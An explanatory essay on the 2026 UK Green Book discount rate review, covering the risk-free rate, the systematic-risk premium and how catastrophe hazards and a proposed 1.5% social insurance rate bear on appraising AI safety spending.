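Freeman and Groom checked their result of 1.875% against the yields on index-linked gilts, British government bonds whose payments rise with inflation. The yield on these bonds is the real return that an investor can earn with very little risk, so it gives an estimate of the risk-free rate that does not depend on δ, μ or g. In June 2026 the Bank of England's figures were 1.7% for ten years, 2.1% for fifteen, 2.2% for twenty and thirty, and 2.0% for forty. Freeman and Groom judged that these yields, the answers to their survey and much of the guidance from other governments were consistent with a rate of 2%, so they recommended 2% instead of 1.875%.

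The rounding hardly matters, since it only lowers the present value of 100 due in thirty years from 57 to 55. How much the bond market supports the formula matters more. If the rare-disaster adjustment could be anything from zero to one percentage point, then with the other terms at their recommended values the formula could have given any rate from 1.375% to 2.375%. Agreement with a yield of about 2% is reassuring, but a fairly wide range of yields would also have agreed with the formula.

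Bond yields can also be distorted. For years they were far below the official British rate, which Freeman and Groom attribute to special factors such as quantitative easing, the central bank's large purchases of bonds. Cordes raised a similar objection to the American 2% rate. By 2026 the distortion may have been upward. According to HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), since the start of the conflict in the Middle East, borrowing costs in all G7 countries had risen to or near their highest levels for decades. Yields from a single month in such a period could be unusually high.

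Freeman and Groom's partial answer is to keep comparing the official rate with real yields. They would treat a large gap between the two as a reason for an early review, and they call for one if real yields stay below zero for a sustained period.

The Green Book rate is a real rate, so it should be compared with real bond yields. Hayden Holmes of the York Health Economics Consortium contrasts the new British rate with a five-year government bond yield of around 5%, which includes compensation for expected inflation. If investors expect inflation of 3%, that yield is a real return of about 2%, which is close to Freeman and Groom's figure.

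### L as a premium for systematic risk

Freeman and Groom recommended a headline rate of 3%, made up of a risk-free rate of 2% and the old L of 1%. They kept the value of L but justified it as a premium for systematic risk, meaning the extent to which a project's benefits rise and fall with the general prosperity of society.

Suppose consumption in five years is equally likely to be 20% above or 20% below its expected level. One project will return 100 in either case. Another will return 120 if people are better off than expected and 80 if they are worse off. Both have an expected benefit of 100, but the second returns more when people are better off, when an extra pound does less good. With μ at 1.25, the second project's return is worth the same as a certain 95. Adding one percentage point to the discount rate has the same effect.

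An older argument, the Arrow–Lind theorem, held that governments should ignore such risks because they have so many projects, and spread the results over so many taxpayers, that the risk of any one project to any one person is negligible. Freeman and Groom think recent evidence makes this hard to support. Spreading the risk works when good results on some projects offset bad results on others, but it does not help when most projects do badly at the same time, because taxpayers are also poorer then.

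The evidence on the right size of the premium is much less consistent than the evidence on the risk-free rate:

- The standard model, which works from the ups and downs of total consumption, gives a very low premium. Allowing for rare disasters raises it to between 0.3% and 0.5%, and Freeman and Groom think that 0.5% is defensible once every source of systematic risk is included.
- Answers to their survey were closer to 1%.
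- Foreign governments that use a similar framework mostly have premiums between 0% and 2%.
- Financial markets suggest 1.9%. Investors in British shares expect to earn about 5% more than the risk-free rate. The average public project is only 0.4 to 0.5 times as sensitive to the economy, and the government can bear risk a little more cheaply than private investors can.

Freeman and Groom weighed these and settled on 1%. With a risk-free rate of 2%, a benefit of 100 due in thirty years is worth 48 today with a premium of 0.5%, 41 with 1% and 32 with 1.9%. The disagreement about L therefore matters far more than the difference between 1.875% and 2%. Their 1% is a compromise between estimates, the highest of which is almost four times the lowest, and it happens to equal the figure HM Treasury already used.

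Freeman and Groom would in principle prefer to give each project its own premium, as many of their academic experts urged. A single premium makes highly cyclical projects look better than they are and undervalues projects whose benefits have little connection with the economy. But Britain has little good evidence on how sensitive different public projects are to the economy, and in countries that publish separate premiums, departments often fail to use them. Freeman and Groom would therefore keep a single premium and require HM Treasury's consent for any exception. The main exception they propose is a 1.5% rate for social insurance projects, which pay off mainly when society suffers a severe loss.

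Changing the meaning of L leaves its former contents without a home. Freeman and Groom deal with them as follows.

| Ingredient of the old L | Where it goes in the 2026 review |
| --- | --- |
| Catastrophe | The rare-disaster deduction from the risk-free rate, and part of the risk premium |
| Obsolescence | The estimate of each project's benefits |
| Individual mortality | Left out of the discount rate |
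| Systemic risk | The new L |

The most surprising change is that catastrophe risk lowers the risk-free rate instead of raising it. HM Treasury used to add to the discount rate because a catastrophe might wipe out a project's benefits. Freeman and Groom subtract half a percentage point because a disaster would leave people poorer and make any certain benefit more valuable to them. The two arguments are compatible because the first applies when the disaster destroys the benefit, and the second when both the benefit and the people who need it survive.

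Human extinction fits the first argument but not the second, because it would leave nobody to value an extra pound. Freeman and Groom explain their adjustments using survivable disasters, including deep recessions, epidemics, wars and terrorist attacks. Their recommended rate does not appear to include a separate allowance for extinction. This omission is significant for AI safety spending, because some of the concern about AI is that it could cause extinction, but an analyst can still include the risk directly in the expected benefits.

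### The cut to 3%

John Healey, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, confirmed the new headline rate of 3% in the Budget of 28 October 2026. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. They also committed HM Treasury to reviewing the discount rate every five years.

The new headline rate does not reveal which parts of the reasoning ministers adopted. Freeman and Groom reach 3% by adding a risk premium of 1% to a risk-free rate of 2%. But the old formula gives the same answer if HM Treasury changes nothing except the growth figure:

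0.5% + 1 × 1.5% + 1% = 3%

In this version, μ is still 1, there is no deduction for rare disasters, and L can still be an allowance for catastrophe. The 3% rate alone does not show whether the meaning of L has changed.

HM Treasury set out its position in a formal response, listed on the same page as its *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026). The response is 19 pages long and appeared on the day of the Budget, according to EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026), and the ministry updated its discounting guidance the same day. The current official meaning of L depends on the response and the updated guidance. The February 2026 guidance and older copies with the 3.5% rate are now only of historical interest.

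If L still includes an allowance for obsolescence, an analyst who also reduces the expected benefits to account for it counts part of that risk twice. If L is purely a risk premium and the analyst makes no such reduction, the appraisal leaves out obsolescence. For the AI testing method described earlier, the second mistake is much worse, because the analyst would value the method as if it were certain to work in ten years, when the chance is only 35%. Estimating obsolescence directly is therefore safer under either meaning of L.

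HM Treasury separately requires analysts to correct for optimism bias, the tendency to underestimate costs and overestimate benefits, by raising cost estimates and lowering benefit estimates. This is another reason not to use the discount rate as a general allowance for things going wrong.

The cut itself has a moderate effect. The next table shows how large a single future benefit must be to justify spending £1 now.

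| Years until the benefit arrives | New British rate, 3% | Old British rate, 3.5% | American rate for programmes, 7% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | £1.34 | £1.41 | £1.97 |
| 20 | £1.81 | £1.99 | £3.87 |
| 30 | £2.43 | £2.81 | £7.61 |

The October cut in the discount rate lowers the benefit a programme must deliver to pass by about 5% if the benefit arrives in ten years and 14% if it arrives in thirty. The University of York describes the new rate as giving significantly more weight to benefits that unfold over decades, which is fair for a railway that was already close to passing. The cut matters less for an AI safety programme, because the estimate of its effect could easily be out by a factor of two. The gap between the British and American rates is also much larger than the cut. A programme with a benefit due in thirty years must deliver about three times as much to pass under the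 American rate as under the British one.

Freeman and Groom wanted to end the special 1.5% rate for health benefits, including avoided deaths. They would instead let the money value of these benefits rise over time and discount it at the ordinary rate. They suggested growth in that value of about 2% a year as an acceptable default until HM Treasury has better evidence on how willingness to pay for health changes with income.

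Under the old 3.5% rate, this method would have made almost no difference. A health benefit worth 100 at today's values and due in thirty years would have been worth 65, compared with 64 under the special rate. Under the new 3% rate it is worth 75, but this falls to 64 if the value of health rises by only 1.5% a year, in line with the new forecast for consumption. For a programme that mainly saves lives, the assumed growth in the value of health can therefore matter as much as the change in the headline rate.

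Freeman and Groom also recommended that departments stop testing their results at different discount rates. They argue that a present value should reflect HM Treasury's single best view of social welfare, and that departments should not be able to choose between several official answers. This would stop a department from picking the rate that favours its project. But the ranges Freeman and Groom consider plausible are wide, so Cordes's case for reporting several rates is as strong in Britain as in the United States.

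Freeman and Groom intend the 3% rate for the smaller, less complex projects that make up most Green Book appraisals and do not alter how rich society becomes. For transformational projects, which might change the economy's growth rate, they recommend an explicit welfare analysis tailored to the project's scale and its effect on the wider economy. If HM Treasury prefers to use a discount rate for these projects, Freeman and Groom would keep the same risk-free rate and allow a different L only where evidence supports it.

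## Appraising spending that lowers the chance of catastrophe itself

An analyst who adds a catastrophe allowance to the discount rate treats the risk as fixed and marks down future benefits to account for it. This is reasonable for a road, because building one does not affect the chance of a catastrophe. But AI safety spending is meant to lower that chance, so an appraisal that uses the same allowance with and without the programme leaves out the reduction in risk that the government is paying for.

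### What a lower hazard rate is worth

Let B be the benefit that society gets every year until a catastrophe ends it for good. Write h for the hazard rate and ρ (rho) for all other discounting. The chance that society is still intact after t years is e^(−ht), and the other discounting multiplies the benefit by e^(−ρt). Adding up all future years gives

value of the future = ∫ B e^(−(ρ + h)t) dt = B / (ρ + h)

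With ρ at 2% and the hazard h at 1% a year, the future is worth B/0.03, or 33.3B. If a safety programme permanently cuts the hazard to 0.9%, the future is worth B/0.029, or 34.5B, a gain to society of about 1.15B. An analyst who uses 3% both with and without the programme gets 33.3B each time and records no gain.

This gain builds up slowly. After ten years, the cut has raised the chance that society is intact from 90.5% to 91.4%, and after fifty years from 60.7% to 63.8%. Half of the discounted gain comes more than 57 years from now.

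A programme might instead reduce the danger only once. Suppose it lowers the probability of a catastrophe at a known date, T years away, by an amount q. Its value is then

q × e^(−(ρ + h)T) × B / (ρ + h)

The last factor is what society would lose at that date. The middle factor discounts the loss to today and allows for the chance that another hazard has ended society first. Here h excludes the danger at the known date. If q is 0.1 percentage points, the date is ten years away, and ρ and h are still 2% and 1%, the programme is worth 0.025B, or about nine days of B.

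Appraisers therefore need to know which years a programme's 0.1 percentage point cut in risk applies to. A cut for this year only is worth about 12 days of B, while the same cut for every year from now on is worth about 14 months of B. Shulman and Thornley's figure of 0.1 points is a cut in the total risk over one decade, so it is much closer to the one-off case.

The table shows both kinds of cut from a starting hazard of 1%, at three values of ρ. The lowest value is the Green Book's pure time preference alone, and the highest is the American rate for spending programmes.

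| Other discounting, ρ | Value of the future | Gain from 0.1 points off this year's risk | Gain from 0.1 points off every year's risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 66.7B | 0.067B | 4.76B |
| 2% | 33.3B | 0.033B | 1.15B |
| 7% | 12.5B | 0.013B | 0.16B |

Moving from 7% to 0.5% multiplies the value of the one-off cut by about five and the value of the permanent cut by 30.

The right ρ depends on what B measures. Nicholas Stern warned in the *Stern Review* (2006), his report on the economics of climate change, that discount rates are for small changes along a given path. When two paths differ greatly, as futures with and without a catastrophe do, an analyst has to work out total welfare on each and compare them. The formula above can handle this if B is all the wellbeing society gets in a year, but then ρ should leave out the wealth term μg, which applies to extra pounds. If B is a sum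 of money, ρ should include the wealth term and B should grow over time, as the money value of health does.

### L as a yearly probability

The 1% hazard in these examples comes from reading the old British catastrophic-risk component, L, literally, as the annual probability of catastrophe. HM Treasury encouraged this reading in February 2026, when it gave 1.0% as its value for "the probability of catastrophic risk". A hazard of 1% a year implies a 63% chance of catastrophe within a century.

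Stern used a tenth of that. He held that the only sound ethical reason for giving less weight to the wellbeing of later generations was that they might never exist, so his pure time preference of 0.1% represented the yearly chance that the world would end, or just under 10% over a century. Even this seemed high to Stern, because it would be remarkable for humanity to have lasted this long if the risk had always been so large. At 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving the 10,000 years or so since farming began would have been about 1 in 22,000. The past is only a partial guide, however, because people have had nuclear weapons for less than a century and advanced AI for much less.

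Some well-known warnings about the future also imply annual hazards below 1%. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, at 1 in 6 within a century. Freeman and Groom quote the astronomer Martin Rees, who thought in 2003 that civilisation had no better than even odds of reaching 2100 without a serious setback.

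| Estimate | Yearly hazard | Chance within 10 years | Chance within a century |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stern, end of the world | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 0.18% | 1.8% | 17% |
| Rees, serious setback | 0.7% | 7% | 50% |
| L taken literally | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The history of L explains why few economists read it this way. Freeman and Groom trace the 1% to a footnote in the 2003 Green Book that cites four papers. Three estimated personal risk of death, and one of these, from 1987, proposed using the average yearly death rate, which was 1.18% in 1975. Only the fourth, from 1992, used the perceived risk of "the end of mankind" within a hundred years.

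The death rate is a poor substitute for extinction risk. Growiec and Prettner (2025) show why in *The Paradox of Doom*, using a model in which each person has a yearly chance m of dying and humanity has a yearly chance M of going extinct. People who care only about their own consumption discount the future at roughly m + M, because dying alone and dying with everyone else are the same to them. A family line that cares equally about its descendants discounts at roughly m + M − b, where b is the birth rate. If births just replace deaths, only M is left. A government planning for a lasting society is in much the same position as the family line, so a 1% death rate is no evidence of a 1% yearly extinction risk.

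Freeman and Groom's review now justifies the 1% as a risk premium, in which case it is not a probability at all.

### Removing the hazard from the rate

Stern restricted his hazard to shocks "exogenous to the issues and choices under examination", such as a meteorite. HM Treasury's February 2026 guidance similarly gave natural disasters "not directly connected to the appraisal" as an example of the risks in L. An AI catastrophe is directly connected to the appraisal of an AI safety programme, so under either definition the programme's discount rate should exclude it. But HM Treasury gave no method for excluding it, and the same one percentage point applied to a safety programme as to a road.

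A workable rule is to exclude from the discount rate the hazard that the project reduces, keep the hazards it doesn't affect, and count the gain once, as a benefit. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the total hazard of 1% consists of 0.4% from AI and 0.6% from everything else, and that a programme cuts the AI part to 0.3%. With ρ at 2%, the appraisal goes as follows.

1. The discount rate is 2% + 0.6% = 2.6%.
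2. The chance of no AI catastrophe by year t is e^(−0.004t) without the programme and e^(−0.003t) with it.
3. The analyst multiplies each year's B by that chance and discounts at 2.6%. The future is worth 33.3B without the programme and 34.5B with it.
4. The benefit of the programme is the difference, 1.15B.

There are several ways to get this wrong:

| What the analyst does | Gain recorded |
| --- | --- |
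| Follows the rule | 1.15B |
| Uses 3% with and without the programme, and leaves out its effect on risk | 0 |
| Puts the AI risk into the expected benefits but also leaves it in the rate | 0.89B |
| Lowers the rate from 3% to 2.9% and also adds the expected value of averted catastrophes | 2.30B |

The third row counts the risk of an AI catastrophe twice. The analyst reduces the expected benefits to allow for it, then discounts them at 3%, a rate that also allows for it. The recorded gain is therefore more than a fifth too small.

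The last row counts the gain twice. Each year, the programme has a 0.1% chance of saving a future worth 33.3B, which is an expected benefit of 0.033B. Discounted at 2.9%, these yearly benefits add up to 1.15B, exactly the gain that the analyst already recorded by lowering the rate. Either calculation is correct on its own, but the last row adds them together.

Including an allowance for catastrophe in the discount rate causes a larger error when the danger is brief. Suppose the only hazard is an AI catastrophe that might happen in exactly ten years. With ρ at 2%, lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.041B. An analyst who also includes a 1% allowance in the rate gets 0.025B, which is 40% too low, because the allowance keeps discounting benefits indefinitely after the danger has passed.

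One way to avoid these mistakes is to keep survival separate from discounting. In *Robust Longterm Comparisons* (2024), Ord multiplies the wellbeing at each date by one factor for time preference and another for the chance that humanity has survived until then. Andrew Leigh, an Australian government minister, does much the same in a lecture that the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). His survival term is 1 while humanity exists and 0 after extinction. A safety programme then changes only the survival term.

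Ord uses this separation to find cases in which the discount rate does not matter. Suppose a risky technology would make life permanently k times better if humanity survived its introduction. Developing it raises expected wellbeing if the chance of survival is more than 1/k, whatever the discount rate, because discounting shrinks the possible gain and the possible loss in the same proportion. This result holds only if the choice leaves later risks unchanged. The discount rate does matter when a government decides on a safety programme, because it has to weigh a cost today against benefits spread over many years.

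The rule is easier to apply to the official rate in the United States than in Britain. The American 7% contains no explicit allowance for catastrophe, so there is nothing to remove. The British 3% also needs no change if L is now purely a risk premium. If L still includes a catastrophe allowance, nobody knows how large it is, and the right rate could be anywhere from 2% to 3%. A benefit of B every year for ever is worth 50B at 2% and 33.3B at 3%. HM Treasury has accepted that the allowance can vary. Its February guidance said that other discount rates might suit overseas aid, partly because catastrophic risk differs between countries.

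### Whether high risk makes safety spending less worthwhile

A higher hazard makes the future worth less, which could weaken the case for protecting it. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the greater the threat of extinction, the less incentive people have to prevent it. Whether this holds for safety spending depends on whether the spending cuts the hazard by a fixed amount or by a fixed proportion. With ρ at 2%, a permanent cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 1.15B if the hazard starts at 1% and 2.38B if it starts at 0.1%, which fits their conclusion. But a programme that permanently removes a tenth of the hazard is worth 1.15B if the hazard starts at 1% and only 0.23B if it starts at 0.1%. The value of a small proportional cut rises with the hazard until the hazard reaches 2% a year, which would mean an 86% chance of catastrophe within a century.

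Removing a tenth of a large risk may well be easier than removing a tenth of a small one. If so, higher risk strengthens the case for spending across most plausible hazards.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more detailed argument along these lines in *High risk, low reward* (2023), starting from a model he credits to Ord. In this model, each century of human existence has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. Nothing else reduces the value of later centuries, so ρ is zero. The future is then worth v(1 − r)/r, which is 4v if the risk is 20% a century and 999v if it is 0.1%.

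Now suppose we reduce this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks alone. The probability of extinction this century falls by f × r. Surviving is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for later ones, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion does not depend on how high the risk was to begin with. Halving it is worth half a century of human existence, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and removing it completely is worth only one century. Ord had reached a similar view in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014), which found that on a simple model the value was large but not overwhelming.

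Thorstad tries more generous assumptions, but they do not help much while the risk stays at 20% a century. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth five ninths of v. If each century is better than the last, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v.

This is a serious objection to the claim Thorstad targets, that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but a much weaker one to government spending, because a programme only has to be worth more than it costs. In his model, removing a thousandth of this century's risk is worth as much as a thousandth of a century of humanity's existence, or more than a month. Few safety programmes would cost nearly that much.

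### If the danger is concentrated in a few years

Thorstad agrees that the value could be far higher if the danger is temporary. In what he calls the time of perils hypothesis, risk is high for a while and then falls permanently to a low level. The table shows his estimates of the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming a risk of 20% a century during the dangerous period.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% a century |
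| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v |

He compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only the weekend and a long life is likely to follow, it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving until Monday. If it lasts all year, that person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

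According to *The discount rate is not zero* (2022), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord's approach in *The Precipice* is to discount the future only for the chance of catastrophe, and to let that chance change over time. He thinks the risk is unusually high now but could fall a long way if humanity gets through the next century or so. A constant allowance for catastrophe, such as L, cannot represent this because it discounts the year 2300 as though the risk would still be as high as it is today.

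Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall so far so soon. If risk is high because of new technology, even more powerful technology might raise it further. He thinks the hope that humanity will grow wiser lacks detail. He takes Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument more seriously. Aschenbrenner expects richer societies to spend more on safety because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. But his model links risk to consumption, whereas the risks from AI and engineered diseases come mainly from technology. He also assumes that societies divide their resources well between consumption and safety, but each country would prefer others to pay for safety.

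*The discount rate is not zero* also predicts that the risk will persist, because old threats remain, new ones appear and dangerous technology becomes cheaper. One reader disagreed in a comment. They thought humanity was more than 50% likely to reach a stable, safe state within a few centuries, through cheap detection of diseases, settlements in space and aligned AI that could block misaligned AI. They added that this outcome need not be nearly certain to make cutting risk now much more valuable. If, in Thorstad's model, there is an even chance that after two centuries the risk drops to 0.1% a century, and otherwise it stays at 20% for ever, then cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 8v. That is half its value if the drop is certain and 80 times its value if the risk never drops. Even a 1% chance of the drop raises the value from 0.1v to about 0.26v.

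The value also depends on how much risk would remain in the safe state. A second reader thought that misaligned AI could keep the risk of extinction between 1% and 5% a century even in a world with aligned AI. In the hopeful case, this would reduce the 16v to between 1.6v and 0.3v. Thorstad deliberately leaves aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period, which is a significant gap when appraising spending on AI safety.

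A further reply is that many catastrophes would leave survivors. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, points out that a nuclear war might kill most people without killing everyone. Some later benefits would then remain, so an analyst should not discount them by the full probability of such a war.

Much of this dispute matters less in an official appraisal, because ρ is not zero. The next table shows the value of the future after the present danger has passed, for different levels of remaining hazard.

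| Other discounting, ρ | Later hazard of 1% a year | Later hazard of 0.1% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100B | 1,000B |
| 2% | 33.3B | 47.6B |
| 7% | 12.5B | 14.1B |

If a government discounts only for the risk of catastrophe, the safer future is worth ten times as much as the more dangerous one. Adding a 2% discount rate reduces this to 1.4 times, and adding a 7% rate reduces it to 1.1 times. A government that uses either rate can therefore appraise AI safety spending without first deciding whether humanity will be safe in the year 2500.

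The appraisal depends on when the present danger will arise. Suppose a programme cuts the total risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, and there are no other hazards. With ρ at 2%, the programme is worth 0.45B if the danger is spread evenly over the next ten years and 0.22B if it is spread over the next hundred. At 7%, the figures are 0.10B and 0.02B.

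## Whether AI safety spending should get a lower discount rate

A British department would normally discount the benefits of AI safety spending at the headline rate of 3%, as it would those of a road. Freeman and Groom proposed half that rate for social insurance projects, which pay off mainly when society suffers a severe loss. Whether preventing an AI disaster is such a project depends on who would survive the disaster and how rich they would be.

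The lower rate makes more difference the later the benefit arrives. The table shows what a benefit of 100 is worth today.

| Years until it arrives | At 3% | At 1.5% | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 74 | 86 | 16% |
| 20 | 55 | 74 | 34% |
| 30 | 41 | 64 | 55% |

If a programme's benefit is proportional to how much it cuts risk, the lower discount rate reduces the cut needed to break even by 14% when the benefit is ten years away and by 36% when it is thirty.

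### Why a benefit is worth more in bad times

Suppose there is a 10% chance that everyone's consumption will have halved by a certain date. With μ at 1.25, an extra pound does about 2.4 times (2^1.25) as much good for people who have lost half their consumption. Three projects each have an expected benefit of £10 million at that date, but deliver it in different circumstances. In the last column, each pound delivered after a halving counts as £2.40.

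| Project | Benefit if consumption holds up | Benefit if consumption halves | Weighted value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pays the same either way | £10m | £10m | £11.4m |
| Pays only if consumption halves | £0 | £100m | £23.8m |
| Pays only if consumption holds up | £11.1m | £0 | £10m |

The first project is the baseline because its benefits arrive whatever happens, so the risk-free rate applies to them. The second project is worth 2.1 times as much as the first, and the third is worth 12% less than the first. A risk premium builds these differences into the discount rate.

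In general, if B is the benefit and w is the weight on an extra pound,

E[wB] = E[w] × E[B] + cov(w, B)

where E stands for an expected value. The first term on the right is what the project would be worth if its size had nothing to do with how well off people are. The covariance, cov(w, B), is positive if benefits tend to be large when people are poor, and negative if they tend to be large when people are rich. An analyst can account for it by adjusting the benefit, which is the certainty-equivalent method that the American rules also allow, or by adjusting the discount rate. Freeman and Groom accept that either can give the right present value.

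A project's beta is the percentage by which its benefits change when national consumption rises by 1%. A toll road with a beta of 0.5 delivers 0.5% fewer benefits than expected when consumption is 1% lower than expected. A project with a negative beta delivers more benefits when consumption falls.

The proposed premium for the average public project is 1%, and the average project has a beta of 0.4 to 0.5. If premiums are proportional to beta, a deduction of half a percentage point (a premium of −0.5%) suits a project with a beta of about −0.2, whose benefits rise by only 0.2% when consumption falls by 1%. A pandemic programme does most of its work during a pandemic, so its beta should be much further below zero. But Freeman and Groom note that betas predict required returns in financial markets less well than theory suggests, which is a reason not to lower the premium fully in proportion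 to beta.

### Why sharing a risk among taxpayers does not remove it

The Arrow–Lind theorem, the 1970 argument that governments can ignore risk premiums, works well for risks unrelated to the rest of the economy.

Suppose a project is equally likely to return £100 million more or £100 million less than expected, and 30 million taxpayers with £30,000 each share the result equally, so each gains or loses £3.33. The cost of bearing a small independent risk is proportional to the square of its size, so dividing the risk among n people reduces each person's cost to 1/n² of the original and the total cost to 1/n. With μ at 1.25, the taxpayers together would pay only about £7,000 to remove the uncertainty.

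Now suppose the project does well exactly when taxpayers do. They each gain the £3.33 when their incomes are 10% above expectations and lose it when they are 10% below. The loss hurts more than the gain helps, because everyone is already short of money when the loss comes. This risk costs each taxpayer about 42 pence, or £12.5 million in total. Spreading the project over more people does not reduce the total, because each person's cost here falls only in proportion to their share.

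If the project instead pays out when incomes are low, the same £12.5 million becomes an extra benefit. Rejecting the Arrow–Lind theorem, as Freeman and Groom do, therefore raises the discount rate for a railway that people use more in prosperous years and lowers it for a programme that protects them from a collapse.

### Rare disasters

Ordinary recessions make little difference to these calculations, because consumption in a rich country rarely moves by more than a few percent in a year. The economist Robert Barro, in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (2006), argued that a small chance of a much larger fall could explain why investors demand much higher returns on shares than on safe bonds. He drew on falls in output during the world wars, the Great Depression and other crises. Freeman and Groom use a disaster model of this kind, and another by Robert Pindyck and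 Neng Wang, in the technical annexes to their review.

Here is a simplified version, using a 1 in 150 chance each year that consumption halves. Let k be the project's benefit after such a disaster as a multiple of its benefit in normal times. Ignoring smaller ups and downs, the premium for a benefit due next year is approximately

(1/150) × (1 − k) × (2.4 − 1)

| Benefit after a disaster, compared with normal | Premium |
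| --- | --- |
| Half as much | +0.5% |
| The same | 0 |
| One and a half times as much | −0.5% |
| Three times as much | −1.8% |

The first row is at the top of the 0.3% to 0.5% range that Freeman and Groom report for models with rare disasters. The third row matches their proposal for social insurance. In this model, their −0.5% fits a project that does 50% more good in a disaster than otherwise, which is weak insurance. The proposed deduction is therefore cautious for programmes that do most of their good in a disaster.

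### The proposed rate of 1.5%

Freeman and Groom define social insurance projects as public interventions designed to reduce severe risks to society as a whole, with their highest returns during acute economic decline. Their examples include pandemic preparedness, measures to avert the largest terrorist attacks, and investments that protect society in wartime. Such projects usually deliver little but are extremely useful when needed, so the standard discount rate can substantially understate their value. Freeman and Groom add that climate economists have long used this logic to justify cutting greenhouse gas emissions.

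The proposed rate is 1.5% for the first thirty years, which is the risk-free 2% minus 0.5%. It falls to 1.0% from year 31 and 0.75% from year 76, staying 1.5 percentage points below the standard rate throughout. Only a third of this gap, the 0.5%, is a deduction for insurance. The rest comes from removing the ordinary 1% premium, and an analyst could justify removing it for any project whose benefits are unrelated to the economy.

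A department would have to persuade HM Treasury that its project had significant social insurance properties before it could use the lower rate. Failing that, it could ask for a project-specific premium if it could show that this was practical, proportionate and based on evidence. An AI safety programme that did not count as insurance might use this route to argue for 2%. At that rate, a benefit of 100 due in ten years would be worth 82 today, compared with 74 at 3% and 86 at 1.5%.

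The cut in the headline rate does not show whether ministers accepted the social insurance proposal in full, in part or not at all. According to the University of York, the Chancellor also announced other amendments to the discount rate. In the review, 1.5% is only a proposal, so a department should check HM Treasury's formal response and revised guidance before using it.

Actuaries, who assess financial risks for insurers and pension funds, took an interest in the proposal before ministers responded. Their British professional body, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), set up a group in 2025 to study how the Green Book handles transformational change. The group's earlier report, *Green Book reform*, was part of the review's evidence. Sara Joslin, a government actuary who volunteers for the IFoA, co-wrote the report, according to the Government Actuary's Department's *GAD volunteer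 co-partners with industry body on report*.

In *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), the IFoA welcomed the review's attention to severe losses and thought social insurance deserved further work. It had also recommended scenario analysis and stress testing, which test how a plan would perform under particular adverse conditions. But it acknowledged that practical and consistent methods for accounting for resilience in decisions remain hard to develop.

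The IFoA group's examples of social insurance include flood defences, climate adaptation and more resilient infrastructure. Some of these would fit Freeman and Groom's definition poorly. A flood can ruin a town while barely affecting national consumption. If national consumption falls by 0.1%, an extra pound for the average person does only about 0.1% more good. The flooded residents are much poorer, but Freeman and Groom would account for this by giving poorer people more weight when estimating the benefits, and would leave the discount rate unchanged.

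The same distinction applies to AI. Preventing AI-assisted fraud protects potential victims from losses, but such fraud does not make the country as a whole much poorer. To qualify for the 1.5% rate, a programme would have to protect people from harm on the scale of a severe pandemic or a war.

### Disasters that leave people poorer

There is a good case for applying the lower rate to AI safety spending when it guards against a disaster that most people would survive. If AI helped someone cause a pandemic or disable the power grid for months, the survivors would badly need whatever the programme had saved. It would be odd to apply a 1.5% rate to pandemic preparedness and a 3% rate to a programme that stops AI from helping to start a pandemic.

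An extra pound does 2.4 times as much good for someone whose consumption has halved, but the benefit of each further pound falls to the ordinary amount as their consumption returns to normal. So when a programme prevents the disaster completely, each pound of loss averted counts for about 1.5 ordinary pounds on average, with μ at 1.25. If consumption would have fallen by only a fifth, the average is about 1.15.

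If an analyst applies these weights directly, the appropriate discount rate is 0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% = 2.375%. This rate omits the deduction for rare disasters because the calculation already includes the disaster. The next table compares the present value of averting an expected loss of 100 in consumption under this method and the official ones.

| Method | Loss due in 10 years | Loss due in 30 years |
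| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard rate, 3% | 74 | 41 |
| Social insurance rate, 1.5% | 86 | 64 |
| Direct weighting, consumption would have halved | 120 | 75 |
| Direct weighting, consumption would have fallen by a fifth | 91 | 57 |

A lower discount rate slightly raises the value of protection from a near disaster and greatly raises the value of protection from a distant one. But how much survivors need an extra pound depends on how much they have lost, not on how many years have passed. A 1.5% rate therefore undervalues protection from a severe AI disaster within ten years and slightly overvalues protection from a milder one thirty years away.

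Direct weighting requires an estimate of how far consumption would fall, which may be little better than a guess. But the estimate is at least visible, whereas a department that simply asks for a 1.5% discount rate can avoid making one.

### Disasters that leave nobody

The insurance argument fails for human extinction because no one would survive to value an extra pound. The value of preventing extinction comes from the lives saved and belongs in the estimate of the benefits.

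Deaths raise a similar difficulty even when some people survive. If a programme prevents a disaster, the people it saves go on living at normal incomes, and the severity of the disaster avoided does not raise the monetary value of their lives. The value of a statistical life tends to rise with income, since richer people can pay more for safety. Benefits measured this way will be somewhat larger in good times, which is a reason for a positive premium. This makes the standard 3% easier to defend than 1.5% for the deaths a programme prevents.

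Many possible catastrophes would kill people and impoverish the survivors. Shulman and Thornley's definition of a global catastrophe allows for up to 4 billion survivors. The survivors' lost consumption could qualify as a loss worth insuring against, even though the deaths would not.

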